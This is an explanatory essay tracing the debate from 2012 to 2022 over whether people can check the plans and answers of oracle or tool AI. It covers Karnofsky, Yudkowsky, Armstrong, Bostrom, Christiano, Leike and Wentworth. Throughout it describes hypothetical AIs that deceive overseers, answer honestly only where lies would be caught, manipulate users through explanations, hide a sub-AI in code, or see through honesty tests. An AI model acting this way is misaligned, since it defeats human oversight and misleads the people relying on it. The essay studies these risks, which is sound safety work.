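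This removes much of the tension when a bad goal produces a plan that looks bad, but it helps less when the plan looks good. A tool with a faulty model of the world, one of the dangers Karnofsky had listed, would use the same model to predict what its plans would do. The team would be testing the goal by reading those forecasts, which could be wrong in just the way that mattered. People can check the forecast for a small plan by carrying out part of it and comparing the result, but they may have no way to check the forecast for a plan that would transform the whole world except by going ahead with it.

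One reader pointed out that the 100 experts might be highly confident that the AI was safe, or might merely have failed to find anything wrong with it. Yudkowsky said he had assumed Karnofsky meant the latter.

How reassuring that is depends on how likely the experts were to notice a flaw. Suppose an argument has a 50% chance of being flawed. If the experts would notice a flaw 90% of the time and they find none, the chance that the argument is flawed falls to about 9%. If they would notice a flaw only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 47%. The same arithmetic applies to a plan from a tool AI, and nobody knows how often people would notice a flaw in a superintelligence's plan.

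Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky was too pessimistic about the experts. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he asked how anyone could know in advance that so many intelligent people would miss something. He considered human values complicated, but not infinitely so. If humanity had two hundred years to work on Friendly AI and faced no penalty for guessing wrong, he would be "pretty relaxed" about the outcome. Karnofsky wanted a tool AI largely because it might let people guess wrong without penalty. They disagreed more about whether a tool could make trial and error safe than about whether trial and error would help.

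### Reasons too long to read

Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's tool a planning oracle and identified four parts of it that nobody knew how to build. It had to understand what the user wanted, model the world, find a good plan without trying every possible action, and explain the plan to the user.

Yudkowsky illustrated the search for a plan with Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly where a given series of turns leads. But according to him, it took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. An AI that planned better than people would have to be able to do this kind of original research. It would also have to settle for good plans instead of perfect ones, and the plan it found would depend on how it searched.

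The cube also shows that checking that a plan works can be much easier than checking that it is the best one. A child can follow a list of 20 turns and see whether it solves the cube, but it is much harder to show that no list of 19 turns would have solved it. Similarly, people may be able to confirm that an oracle's plan would achieve its aim but not whether the oracle passed over a safer one.

Yudkowsky's next example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose it recommends moving a pawn and warns that the player will otherwise lose. If the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, with a score at the end of each branch. Reading a billion sequences at one per second would take about 32 years, and the player would still have to decide whether to trust the formula behind the scores, which estimates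 who is ahead.

The reasons for some chess moves are much shorter. Suppose a program reports that White can force checkmate in two moves, and Black has 30 possible replies to the first. A person can check this by going through 30 lines of play. With 30 replies at every turn, a checkmate in three moves has 900 lines, and a checkmate in five moves has 810,000. That is too many for a person to check, but a simple program can check them all because the rules define checkmate.

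A player could also test the machine's advice by trying the move she prefers. If she moves her knight instead and loses her queen four moves later, she learns why the knight move was bad without reading the tree. Karnofsky had roughly this kind of display in mind. But it would teach her only about the moves she thought to try, and it would not prove that moving the pawn was right.

The protein example is closer to what people hoped to get from an oracle. The oracle prints a DNA sequence and a statement that the sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Yudkowsky wrote that if people asked why the sequence would work, they could not verify for themselves even that the chain would fold into the shape the oracle described. After taking a dozen answers "on faith",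 they would probably require the oracle to give only plans they could understand.

### When a plan has to be understandable

That requirement means the AI has to find words that will produce a certain state of mind in the reader, as well as a plan with a good outcome. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky restated "describe the consequences" in more mathematical terms, as choosing the explanation that most increases the match between what the user believes and what is true. An AI can improve that match by informing the user, but also by changing the world to fit what the user already believes.

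Yudkowsky took an example from a reader called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will die soon whatever he does, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that he will despair and kill himself, which would make the report true and get rid of the disease at no cost. The patient understands every word of the answer, and the forecast is accurate.

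Yudkowsky did not think that replacing accuracy with some other measure would solve the problem. If the AI aimed for good outcomes, it might lie whenever that would lead to a better result. If it aimed for happy users, it might persuade them to take drugs. He claimed only that "just make suggestions" was much harder to turn into a safe program than it sounded, not that any of these failures was certain.

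The disease example works only if the AI takes account of how people will react to its report, which Karnofsky's tool might not do. Readers discussed this point under Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, using the example of a request for a sturdy bridge. Suppose one design would be worth 100 points if the council built it but has only a 10% chance of approval, while another would be worth 60 points and has a 90% chance. A program that scores each design as if the council had already built it ranks the first higher, by 100 points to 60, while one that scores the effect of recommending each design ranks the second higher, by 54 points to 10.

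More persuasive writing raises a program's score only if that score measures the effect of its recommendations. The program in Karnofsky's sketch seems to score actions as if somebody had already taken them, which supports his claim that a tool would have no reason to trick anyone. But a program that doesn't account for its readers' reactions also can't detect when they have misunderstood.

One reader suggested a way to separate planning from persuasion. The AI would plan inside a model of the world in which an imaginary user always did as recommended, and would then report the same recommendations to the real user. It would have no reason to manipulate the imaginary user, because a plain instruction would be enough. Yudkowsky called this "in a certain sense ingenious" but asked how the program would report the actions and the reasons for them, and whether anyone would check for systematic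 differences between the altered model and the real world.

### Karnofsky's rejoinder

In the comments on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Karnofsky made his proposal more precise by applying it to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but its equations are exact enough to argue about. Karnofsky imagined a program that used AIXI's equations to compute the best policy and printed it in a readable form. People could ask how the policy would affect anything they cared about. Fixed procedures would print the policy and answer the questions, so no part of the program would be choosing its words to achieve a goal.

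People would examine the policy and keep adjusting the program until the policy looked safe and desirable. They would then carry out the policy themselves. They would hand over more of the work only after this had gone well many times.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI has no readable description of the world to print. It predicts only its own inputs, using an enormous collection of programs that could represent the world in any way. A fixed procedure therefore could not look up what a policy would do to hospitals, for example.

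He also raised an objection that does not depend on AIXI. When people ask what effect a plan will have, they mean the effects that matter to them. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the program doesn't treat music as important, it may describe both plans in the same words. Listing every effect would not solve this, because nobody would finish reading the list. Armstrong and his co-authors had the same difficulty with forecasts about taxes, where no formal rule could identify which omissions would mislead.

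Karnofsky agreed that these problems sounded difficult, but thought programmers had often solved them in practice. He could not understand the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but the route map showed him what the software recommended and roughly why. Developers had built displays like this by running their software and improving it, rather than first proving it safe and useful. He saw no reason more general AI should be different.

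Yudkowsky replied with the example of the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would find it much harder to work out why it had recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of finding out. Neither offered evidence about what the builders could explain.

Another reader pointed out a more important difference, which is that Google Maps presents its routes well because its human designers already knew that drivers want to see roads, distances and times. A general tool would have to work out what people need to see when the answer is a new drug or a new tax system. If its criterion for "useful" information was slightly wrong, it might present a plan in a way that wins approval instead of helping people judge it. Displays like Karnofsky's should therefore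 work best where people already know which questions to ask, and be least reliable for open-ended questions, where people may not know what they have failed to ask about.

Yudkowsky saw some value in transparency. He planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, and expected this to account for perhaps 30% of the total difficulty. He also admitted he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human has to approve an AI's suggestion.

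### Long lists and short summaries

Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* considers what people would have to read if they asked a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. If it offered two plans, killing everybody or curing all diseases, the choice would be easy. But the list might start with many ways of killing everybody, then many ways of lobotomising everybody, and never reach a plan that anyone would want. Armstrong thought even that list would be valuable, because it would show that the AI had misunderstood the goal, and people could correct it and try again.

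Small variations could make the list far too long. A plan with 20 independent yes-or-no choices has 1,048,576 versions, and reading one per minute would take about two years without a break. Software could group similar plans together, but somebody would have to specify which differences matter. For example, two versions of a vaccination programme might differ only in where the clinics are, or only in whether the vaccine makes people infertile.

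Armstrong expected the plans to consist of instructions to run a certain program, fund a certain laboratory or email a certain politician, without titles such as "kill everybody" to reveal their purpose. People would have to rely on the AI's summary to learn what the plans would lead to. He concluded that the ability to summarise was "nearly the entirety of the problem". If the AI's aim was for people in the future to agree that its summary had been good, it might recommend a plan to take over the world and alter their minds until they agreed.

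People could not solve this by asking for several summaries and choosing the best, because they wouldn't know what the summaries had left out. They could train the AI on small problems where they knew what a summary should include, but Armstrong saw no guarantee that it would summarise equally well when a plan affected the whole future of humanity. He thought occasional checks would make a tool safer than an agent free to act, though they were "hardly weighty as a security measure".

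Human involvement rules out some plans. If a plan tells people to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, they will refuse or soon stop, whereas an agent could carry on. But if the AI takes this into account, it will favour plans that people do not want to stop until it is too late. One reader objected that Armstrong had assumed an AI whose reasoning nobody could see, while Karnofsky probably had in mind something more transparent and less powerful. Armstrong ended by calling a tool safer than a free agent, "but not by much", and preferred to study oracles.

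People may also skip reading an AI's plans to save time. In the discussion of *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, one reader considered a task in which the human part takes 10% of the time. Even if the AI does everything else instantly, the whole task becomes only ten times faster. Going any faster requires shortening or dropping the human part, and a company or an army with competitors might well do that. Karnofsky had already replied to a similar argument that programmers reckless enough to do this would probably not use a theory of friendliness either. That may be right, but it doesn't make people any more likely to keep reading a tool's plans.

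Readers returned to the question in 2023, in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*. One reader thought developers would build agents unless they coordinated not to. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, partly because AI had become more general than supporters of tool AI had expected. Developers have since built many systems that act for long periods without a person approving every step.

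### Checking the protein in a laboratory

Yudkowsky's protein example needed a qualification even in 2012. People could not confirm how a new protein would fold by reading its sequence, but they could make the protein and measure its shape. Scientists have measured protein shapes since the late 1950s, at first by firing X-rays at protein crystals. The work could take years, and some proteins would not crystallize, but it did not require trusting whoever had proposed the sequence.

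Predicting a protein's shape has also become routine since then. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest to predict proteins' shapes from their sequences before laboratory measurements of those shapes are published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins by computer. A biologist who received a sequence from an oracle today could predict its shape within hours.

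Having a separate program recompute the answer would be much better than taking it on faith. The check would not be completely independent if the oracle and the program had learned from the same public collection of protein structures, because both might make the same mistake. Some proteins also have no single fixed shape to predict. For these reasons, the biologist would still want to make the protein.

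Experiments are especially useful here because good proteins are hard to find. There are more than 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, too many to try them all, but a laboratory can easily make and test a few dozen that a computer has proposed. It doesn't matter much if most of them fail, provided that they are confined to a test tube.

In January 2025, Susana Vázquez Torres, Baker and colleagues reported proteins they designed by computer to block toxins in the venom of cobras and related snakes. The proteins bound tightly to the toxins, and their measured shapes closely matched the designs. The proteins also protected mice from a lethal dose of one type of toxin. A biologist who couldn't follow the program's calculations could still learn all of this by experiment.

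Measuring the protein's shape showed that the design had folded as planned, but a protein can do that and still be useless as a medicine. The binding tests showed that it attached to its target, but not what else it might attach to in a living body. The tests in mice showed that it could protect a whole animal from that toxin. None of these experiments established that it would save a person bitten by a cobra, since the venom contains many other substances and the patient may not reach hospital until hours later. Yudkowsky's cancer cure would need a similar series of tests, followed by trials in patients.

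The drug TGN1412 shows how a harmful protein can pass the earlier tests. It was an antibody, a protein that attaches to a specific target, and its developers hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune disease. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers one five-hundredth of the dose that had appeared safe in monkeys. All six became critically ill within hours but survived. Researchers later traced the difference to a type of immune cell that carries the drug's target in people but not in those monkeys.

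The trial did reveal the danger before anyone had given the drug to thousands of people, but it severely harmed six. Nobody had designed TGN1412 to get past the animal tests. An oracle with the goal of harming people could search for this sort of difference between monkeys and humans.

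## 2013 to 2014: Bostrom's Superintelligence and the place of the objection in the literature

Bostrom stated the objection in a single bracketed sentence of *Superintelligence* (2014). After recommending that people check a random sample of an oracle's answers, he conceded that this cannot give them trustworthy answers to questions they are unable to check, because a deceptive oracle may answer truthfully only where it thinks they could catch a lie. The book introduced oracles to far more readers than the earlier papers and posts had, but its chapter on them is mostly about how to control them.

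### What people could ask an oracle they distrust

Bostrom thought an untrustworthy oracle could still be useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. His main example was a mathematical proof. He also imagined an oracle that accepted only questions in a formal language and could instantly solve problems that would take the world's mathematicians a century.

Bostrom thought answers outside logic and mathematics often took a lot of work to verify, and proposed checking a random sample as a "bulk discount". He also kept the idea of comparing several oracles, using a simple mechanism to show people an answer only if all the oracles agreed on it. In a note, he explained that this suits oracles better than machines that act, because many different actions may achieve a goal equally well, whereas a well-framed question has only a few suitable answers, such as "yes" and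 "no". But yes-or-no questions also make it easier for deceptive oracles to agree, and Bostrom claimed only that the method might provide "weak verification".

Bostrom also suggested that researchers could ask an oracle whether an AI design that somebody claimed was safe had any significant flaw and, if so, have it explain the flaw in twenty words or less. He thought such a hint could be valuable even if people actively distrusted the oracle, because they could follow it up themselves.

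This replaces a question whose answer is hard to check with one whose answer is sometimes easy to check. It may be impossible to confirm that a design is safe, but if the oracle points to a line of code that lets the AI disable its own off switch, an engineer can look at the line. If the oracle reports no flaw, however, the researchers have learned very little, since a hostile oracle would say the same about a design it wanted them to build.

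Bostrom imposed the word limit because he feared that a superintelligence might need very little communication to manipulate people, and he warned against asking too many such questions. If grammar and sense allow only 30 plausible options for each word, the 20-word limit still leaves the oracle almost 100 bits of choice, compared with the roughly 10 bits it needs to pick one design out of 1,000.

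### What changed after the 2012 paper

The chapter leaves out much of the practical advice that Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg had given two years earlier, including their general preference for solutions that people can reverse or understand and their contrast between a bulldozer and a world economy. It also omits their objection that oracles might all converge on the answer their listeners want to hear. The chapter replaces their hope for a simple, checkable version of friendly AI with the more modest idea of asking for hints.

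Bostrom kept the problem of defining a useful answer. An oracle that accepts open-ended questions needs a way to rank true answers by how informative they are. Otherwise, he noted, someone who asked about the next election might receive a perfectly accurate list of the projected positions and momenta of nearby particles.

He also explained more clearly how a specification gap can do harm through an oracle. If a powerful search finds a plan that meets the stated criterion in an unintended way, the plan can do as much harm when the user carries it out as when a machine does. Being able to refuse the plan protects the user only if they can recognise what is wrong with it.

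Bostrom illustrated strange solutions with experiments that used artificial evolution to design circuits. In one, the computer had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal, without a capacitor, which seemed indispensable. The researchers examined the successful design and at first concluded that it "should not work". They then discovered that the circuit was acting as a radio, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them.

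In Bostrom's example, experts who read the design thought it would fail, but a bench test showed that it worked. Neither check revealed that it depended on nearby computers, so it would presumably have stopped working in an empty room. The program that produced it was very simple and had no intent to deceive. Elsewhere in the chapter, Bostrom preferred an oracle's blueprint to a genie's finished product partly because people could inspect the blueprint, but his example suggests that inspection may miss the important part.

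In 2012 Bostrom and his co-authors had concluded that oracles were probably safer than unrestricted AI. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that the ranking was not so easy to determine. His main reason was that an oracle could give its operator enormous power, which the operator might abuse or use unwisely. He did not base this doubt on the difficulty of checking answers.

### People who could check but don't

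Armstrong had less faith in checking than the 2012 paper's recommendations might suggest. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he recommended random tests of an oracle's answers but judged such checks "probably too uncertain to rely on" and expected little benefit from studying them further. He thought researchers should work mainly on the oracle's motives.

He was also sceptical of testing an oracle's honesty with bait, such as extra computing power in a place it has been ordered not to touch. This might catch a fairly stupid AI during development, but a superintelligent one would recognise the trap, so passing the test would not show that an oracle was obedient.

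Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy raised a different difficulty in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a 2013 MIRI survey. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of intellectual work.) They argued that the nominal decision-makers might lack the time, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify an oracle's advice. They cited an earlier discussion of APACHE, a computer system that helps doctors assess patients in intensive care. If doctors came to trust it enough, they might follow its recommendations automatically, and a doctor who disagreed might find it hard to say so. Officials might likewise follow an oracle because nobody would blame them for doing so.

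Only some of these reasons concern answers that are too difficult to check. A doctor may be able to examine a patient again but not have time because twenty others are waiting. An answer that could be verified is no safer if nobody verifies it. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that even a system that only gives advice must be designed not to give advice contrary to human values.

### The malaria cure

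The most direct argument of these years about checking an AI's advice took place in October 2013. Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser from MIRI, along with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). (Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell.)

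By then Karnofsky could fairly state the case against his own proposal. He said there was a good argument that a tool's plan might be too complicated for anyone to read, but he regarded this as only a possibility. He still thought making AI friendly was so hard that researchers had almost no chance of managing it until they had better AI to help. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete proposal for how people would supervise such an AI, and expected to be able to show how the AI would kill them.

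In his example of what he feared, people ask an AI for computer code to run a laboratory that will design proteins to cure malaria. The code works, but it also contains the beginnings of a small AI. The larger AI discloses this only in an explanation that is too hard to follow, where the small AI appears as a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The users give up on the explanation and run the code because they want to cure malaria.

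Amodei doubted that this would go unnoticed. A world with the extra AI in it would eventually look very different from one without it, so people could ask for forecasts of both and compare them. Yudkowsky agreed that people might catch the problem that way, unless somebody had forbidden the AI to look more than a year ahead. When Steinhardt asked why anyone would do that, Yudkowsky answered that someone might think it safer, since the AI couldn't then make long-term plans.

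Amodei's method has the advantage that people can be alarmed by the forecast without understanding the code, but it depends on the forecast being honest. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks the AI what colour the sky will be in twenty years, and it answers that there will be no sky because tiny machines will have consumed the Earth. Asked why, it gives a twenty-page explanation. Amodei said he would reject the plan and shut the AI off. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might predict that doing so would bring the same disaster a year sooner. Amodei said that people should believe this only if they were very confident in the AI's concepts, values and honesty. Steinhardt added that without such confidence it was already dangerous to use the machine as an oracle.

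Yudkowsky did accept that some work can be used without trusting its source. He said that if part of a system only had to produce proofs, he wouldn't care what produced them, as long as it wasn't a hostile superintelligence that could break out of its confinement. Christiano had made a similar argument in 2010.

He also distinguished mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. If an AI believes that objects fall upwards, its predictions fail and the rest of the system can detect the error. If somebody alters a tenth of its values, its predictions may all still come true. As he put it, "reality doesn't bite back". He was discussing errors inside an AI, but the distinction also applies to its advice. If doctors follow an oracle's malaria plan, counting cases afterwards may show that its forecast was wrong, but can't by itself show whether the cure was worth what people gave up for it.

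### Who could judge a theory of friendliness?

The meeting also showed how hard it would be to find people competent to check an oracle's research on friendliness. Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed theories of friendly AI seldom attacked their own ideas the way computer security experts learn to. Karnofsky thought this was because few people took the subject seriously, and he expected good academics to become much better at it if they did.

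Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky was judging others by how much they agreed with what he already considered settled. Yudkowsky said he could understand why it looked that way from the outside. If five people who had all thought about the problem could not agree on how to recognise a competent critic, they would have had trouble appointing a panel to examine an oracle's theory.

### How prominent the objection was

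In a later LessWrong discussion, Sotala complained that the main papers on oracles had considered only whether containment would work, which he thought left the impression that successful containment would be enough. He named *Thinking inside the box*, articles by David Chalmers (2010) and Yampolskiy (2012), and a 2016 paper by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy. He meant that they had left out the danger of several organisations having oracles for a long time. He was not referring to the difficulty of checking answers.

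Two of the titles, *Leakproofing the Singularity* and *The AGI Containment Problem*, support his description. The description is less fair to *Thinking inside the box*, whose random checks, comparisons and preference for some questions over others all concern the answers. In their conclusion, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also named accuracy as a separate problem from containment. But they treated verification as one precaution among many. So did Armstrong in his companion paper, which gives random testing and comparison a paragraph each, and Bostrom in his chapter.

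Verification appeared as a separate argument mainly in less formal writing. Christiano's 2010 posts depend on the difference between answers a program can check and those it can't. Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky relies heavily on plans whose reasons nobody can follow, and participants at the 2013 meeting kept returning to the same problem. The survey is a partial exception among the academic works, since it argues directly but briefly that people might not verify advice.

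By 2014 people in the field knew the objection, but it was not their main reason for doubting oracles. Grace's *Superintelligence 15* says *Thinking inside the box* appears to be the main paper on the subject. Her summary of the chapter mentions that an oracle with the wrong goals might still be useful, but leaves out Bostrom's condition that its answers be easy to verify. Her topics for further research do include whether an AI could describe its predictions well enough for people to evaluate the outcomes.

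Verification has a small place in the published papers, which probably reflects their authors' priorities. Papers may understate some of their authors' worries. Another participant in Sotala's discussion claimed that serious researchers had always assumed that a single project would have to use its oracle quickly to gain a decisive lead, but could hardly write this in an academic journal. Sotala found that plausible. But nobody had a similar reason to keep quiet about verification.

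### What these writers assumed about AI

Most of these authors pictured an AI whose goals its builders had written down, or at least could find and read. Bostrom recommended cleanly separating an AI's values from its beliefs, so that there would be "a known place where we could inspect its final values". Armstrong compared giving an oracle its motives by writing a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, with training it by rewarding good behaviour. He thought training would be much easier, but that confirming what the oracle had learned would be much harder. Having the oracle's code would not help people who didn't understand it.

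This assumption was becoming outdated at the time of the 2013 meeting. Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around". A neural network learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, and today's language models contain billions of them. Developers can read every number, but they won't find a goal written in any particular one.

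This matters most for trust in the oracle, because people who can't read its goals can't confirm that it aims to inform them, and so they lack a reason to believe answers they can't check. Proving that an AI would keep its goals as it rewrote itself, as Yudkowsky hoped to do, also requires a formal statement of those goals.

People must then rely more on testing, and Yudkowsky described the limits of testing at the meeting. After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel, but he would not trust an AI that had become superintelligent since the tests, because its circumstances would have changed too much. Armstrong's warning about training has also become more relevant. He thought an oracle that learned from human approval would learn which responses win approval, and so would practice manipulating people.

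Another early worry, that an oracle would misunderstand ordinary words, has become weaker. Programmers who had to define every concept by hand might well have built such an oracle. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and usually interpret questions correctly, although that doesn't guarantee honest answers.

None of this affects how hard it is to check an economic plan. The difficulty would be the same whether the plan came from a machine with one line of readable goals, a neural network or a committee of honest economists.

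## 2015 to 2026: Whether people can judge an AI's alignment research

After 2014, the debate over whether people could verify an oracle's answers gradually became a debate over whether they could judge an AI's research. Bostrom and Karnofsky had both hoped that an AI could help people make later AIs safe. People in the field increasingly called this work alignment research, meaning research on how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. An AI that did this research would produce designs, experiments and arguments, and people would have to decide which of them to trust.

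### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky took the idea of a checkable oracle to its extreme on Arbital, in an imagined conversation between Alice, who proposes precautions, and Bob, who criticizes them. Alice seals the oracle in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob thinks a machine much cleverer than Alice might find a way to misuse the radio or manipulate whoever reads its messages. She limits its answers to a few bits, sent at a fixed time, and suggests asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob replies that any answer could steer people towards a future that suits the oracle.

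Alice then restricts the oracle to proofs. People choose a theorem in advance, and the oracle looks for a proof from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and prints 1 if it is valid or 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker, and nobody ever sees the proof.

Bob agrees that this might work, but complains that the oracle is now useless. Alice suggests that it could advance mathematics by two centuries. Bob answers that researchers at MIRI rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove. He says that if they had always had the oracle, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead but their own field perhaps a month, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. Alice proposes letting the oracle suggest theorems too. Bob objects that this would give it many more ways to influence the design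 of future AIs, perhaps by hiding a flaw in a framework that looks sound.

A companion entry, *Relevant limited AI*, uses a similar machine to illustrate the open problem of finding an AI that is restricted enough to be much safer but can still prevent a catastrophe. An oracle that only helped engineers find errors in aircraft software would be useful to them but would not solve this problem.

How useful a provability oracle would be depends on how much people can state formally. According to *Provably safe systems*, people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to define limits on what an AI may do. If so, many theorems would be worth proving. Such precise modeling is plausible for a computer chip, but a proof about an economy would apply only to the model, and economists would still have to decide whether real people behave as the model assumes.

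### The counterfactual oracle

In 2017, Armstrong proposed a way to get predictions from an oracle without giving it a reason to influence events. An oracle that aims only for accuracy may favour a prediction that makes itself come true, such as a public forecast that a shaky bank will fail. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if it expected nobody to read it. A simple version works like this:

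1. The oracle writes its answer before anyone can see it.
2. A random device hides the answer 1% of the time and shows it to people otherwise.
3. If the device hides the answer, people wait for the event and score the answer against what happened.
4. If people read the answer, the oracle gets a fixed score, whatever it wrote.

If S is the score an answer would earn when nobody reads it, and c is the fixed score, the oracle's expected score is 0.01 × S + 0.99 × c. The oracle's answer can change only S, so it maximizes its expected score by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

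Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast. If the oracle publicly predicts failure, the chance rises to 95%, and if it publicly predicts survival, the chance falls to 8%. An ordinary oracle that earns a point for being right will predict failure, because that gives it a 95% chance of the point instead of 92%. A counterfactual oracle earns points only for answers that nobody sees, so it predicts survival, which has a 90% chance of being right.

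This removes one reason to mislead people, provided that the oracle's only goal is its score. But people need an event to score the answer against, and no single event shows whether an economic plan was good. They could ask the oracle to predict the report that twenty economists would write after studying the question for a year without seeing the oracle's answer. When the device hid the answer, the economists would do the study, and people would score the oracle by comparing the two reports. The other 99% of the time, people would get the predicted report at once and save a year, but the oracle would be aiming to reproduce what the economists would write, including their mistakes.

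### Whether people could check a plan that matters

Language models later made it more realistic to hand research to an AI. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wanted to train an AI to do alignment research while people evaluated its work. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argued that "Evaluation is easier than generation", and he thought this held for alignment research too. He also considered the goal fairly modest, since the AI would only have to make more progress on alignment than people could.

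Earlier that year, Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, had argued that people could not check any AI output powerful enough to save them. His argument, which he spread over several entries in a long list, is roughly this:

1. A safe but weak AI doesn't help for long, because somebody else will soon build a dangerous one.
2. A careful developer must therefore use a powerful AI for some very large task that stops everybody else, which Yudkowsky called a pivotal act.
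3. To plan such an act, the AI must know things that people don't, or they could do it already.
4. People who lack this knowledge can't work out all the effects of the plan.
5. They therefore can't make sure that the plan is safe before carrying it out, and they may not survive a mistake.

To show how large a task he had in mind, Yudkowsky gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said he didn't recommend this.

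His best example for the fourth step is an air conditioner. Even given the complete design, people in the thirteenth century would not understand why the air came out cold, because they would not know the physics it relied on. He expected a superintelligence to know facts about the human mind that people do not, so that they could watch it persuade them and still not understand why the persuasion worked.

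People in the thirteenth century could have switched the machine on and felt the cold air, but they would have had more trouble discovering what else it did. Manufacturers understood the physics when they began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, but chemists did not realise until 1974 that these gases could damage the ozone layer.

Christiano (2022) replied later in June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that a very powerful AI with bad goals would leave people little control over their future, but disagreed with most of the steps that led Yudkowsky to reject checking. He thought that nobody needed a pivotal act and that AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow.

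He also expected AI to become useful for research well before it became catastrophically dangerous. It could suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes, and much of its science might develop in a way people would recognise. He wrote that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He accepted that people had to succeed on the first attempt where failure could kill everyone, but thought they could learn a great deal from experiments before then.

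Christiano said he was mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them, and that his hopes did not depend mainly on this claim about verification. If AI contributes to research through many small results, people can test each one before relying on it, which makes Yudkowsky's fourth step less important. That step becomes important again if people must eventually use all those results to decide whether a much more powerful AI is safe to use.

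Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI safety had no way to recognise real progress. Christiano did not go that far, but he agreed that many alignment projects did not address the main difficulties, and thought researchers tended to choose whatever was easiest to work on. If people often misjudge which human research matters, they will probably do no better with research from an AI that might be trying to mislead them.

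Yudkowsky thought people might be able to understand the solution. He wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In 2010, LessWrong readers had discussed asking an untrusted AI for such a textbook. A false textbook might be as easy to follow as a genuine one.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

In December, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed the general principle that verification is easier than generation. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth (2022) argued that people believe it partly because they think of problems in NP, roughly those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For many of these problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one, but that doesn't show the same is true of problems outside NP.

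His counterexample was a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a single word. But no method can always determine whether an arbitrary program halts, so checking a program can be impossible.

A reader suggested another counterexample, the task of producing a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Someone can do this by multiplying two primes, but a person who receives only the result has to factor it to check. Sending the primes along with the number solves the problem. Several critics of Wentworth's post made a similar point about programs. A checker who receives a program that doesn't obviously halt can ask for a simpler one or a proof that it halts.

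This works when people can recognise a clear case. One participant replied that it fails against an adversary, who will look for an answer that seems clear but isn't. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects a reviewer to find every error. If reviewers faced execution for missing one, hardly anybody would feel competent to review. A defender of checking answered that nobody would then feel competent to write a paper either. The defender also thought that delegating work to AI required only a meaningful chance of catching a fraud.

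That may be enough if people can punish or retrain an AI they catch cheating, but not if a single fraud would be fatal.

The defender's best example was a security flaw in software. People can usually confirm a flaw easily once somebody has pointed it out, even though confirming that a large program has none is extremely hard. The defender looked at entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that even non-experts could quickly see most of the tricks when somebody explained them. People could therefore have one AI look for flaws in another's work and check only the flaws it reports.

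Another reader asked how this would ever end, since an AI that reports no more flaws may have missed or concealed one. Bostrom's twenty-word hints have the same limitation.

Leike accepted that there were exceptions. In his recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he mentioned that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He thought the important question was whether the exceptions included anything people wanted from AI, and claimed that academic research, including alignment research, was not an exception.

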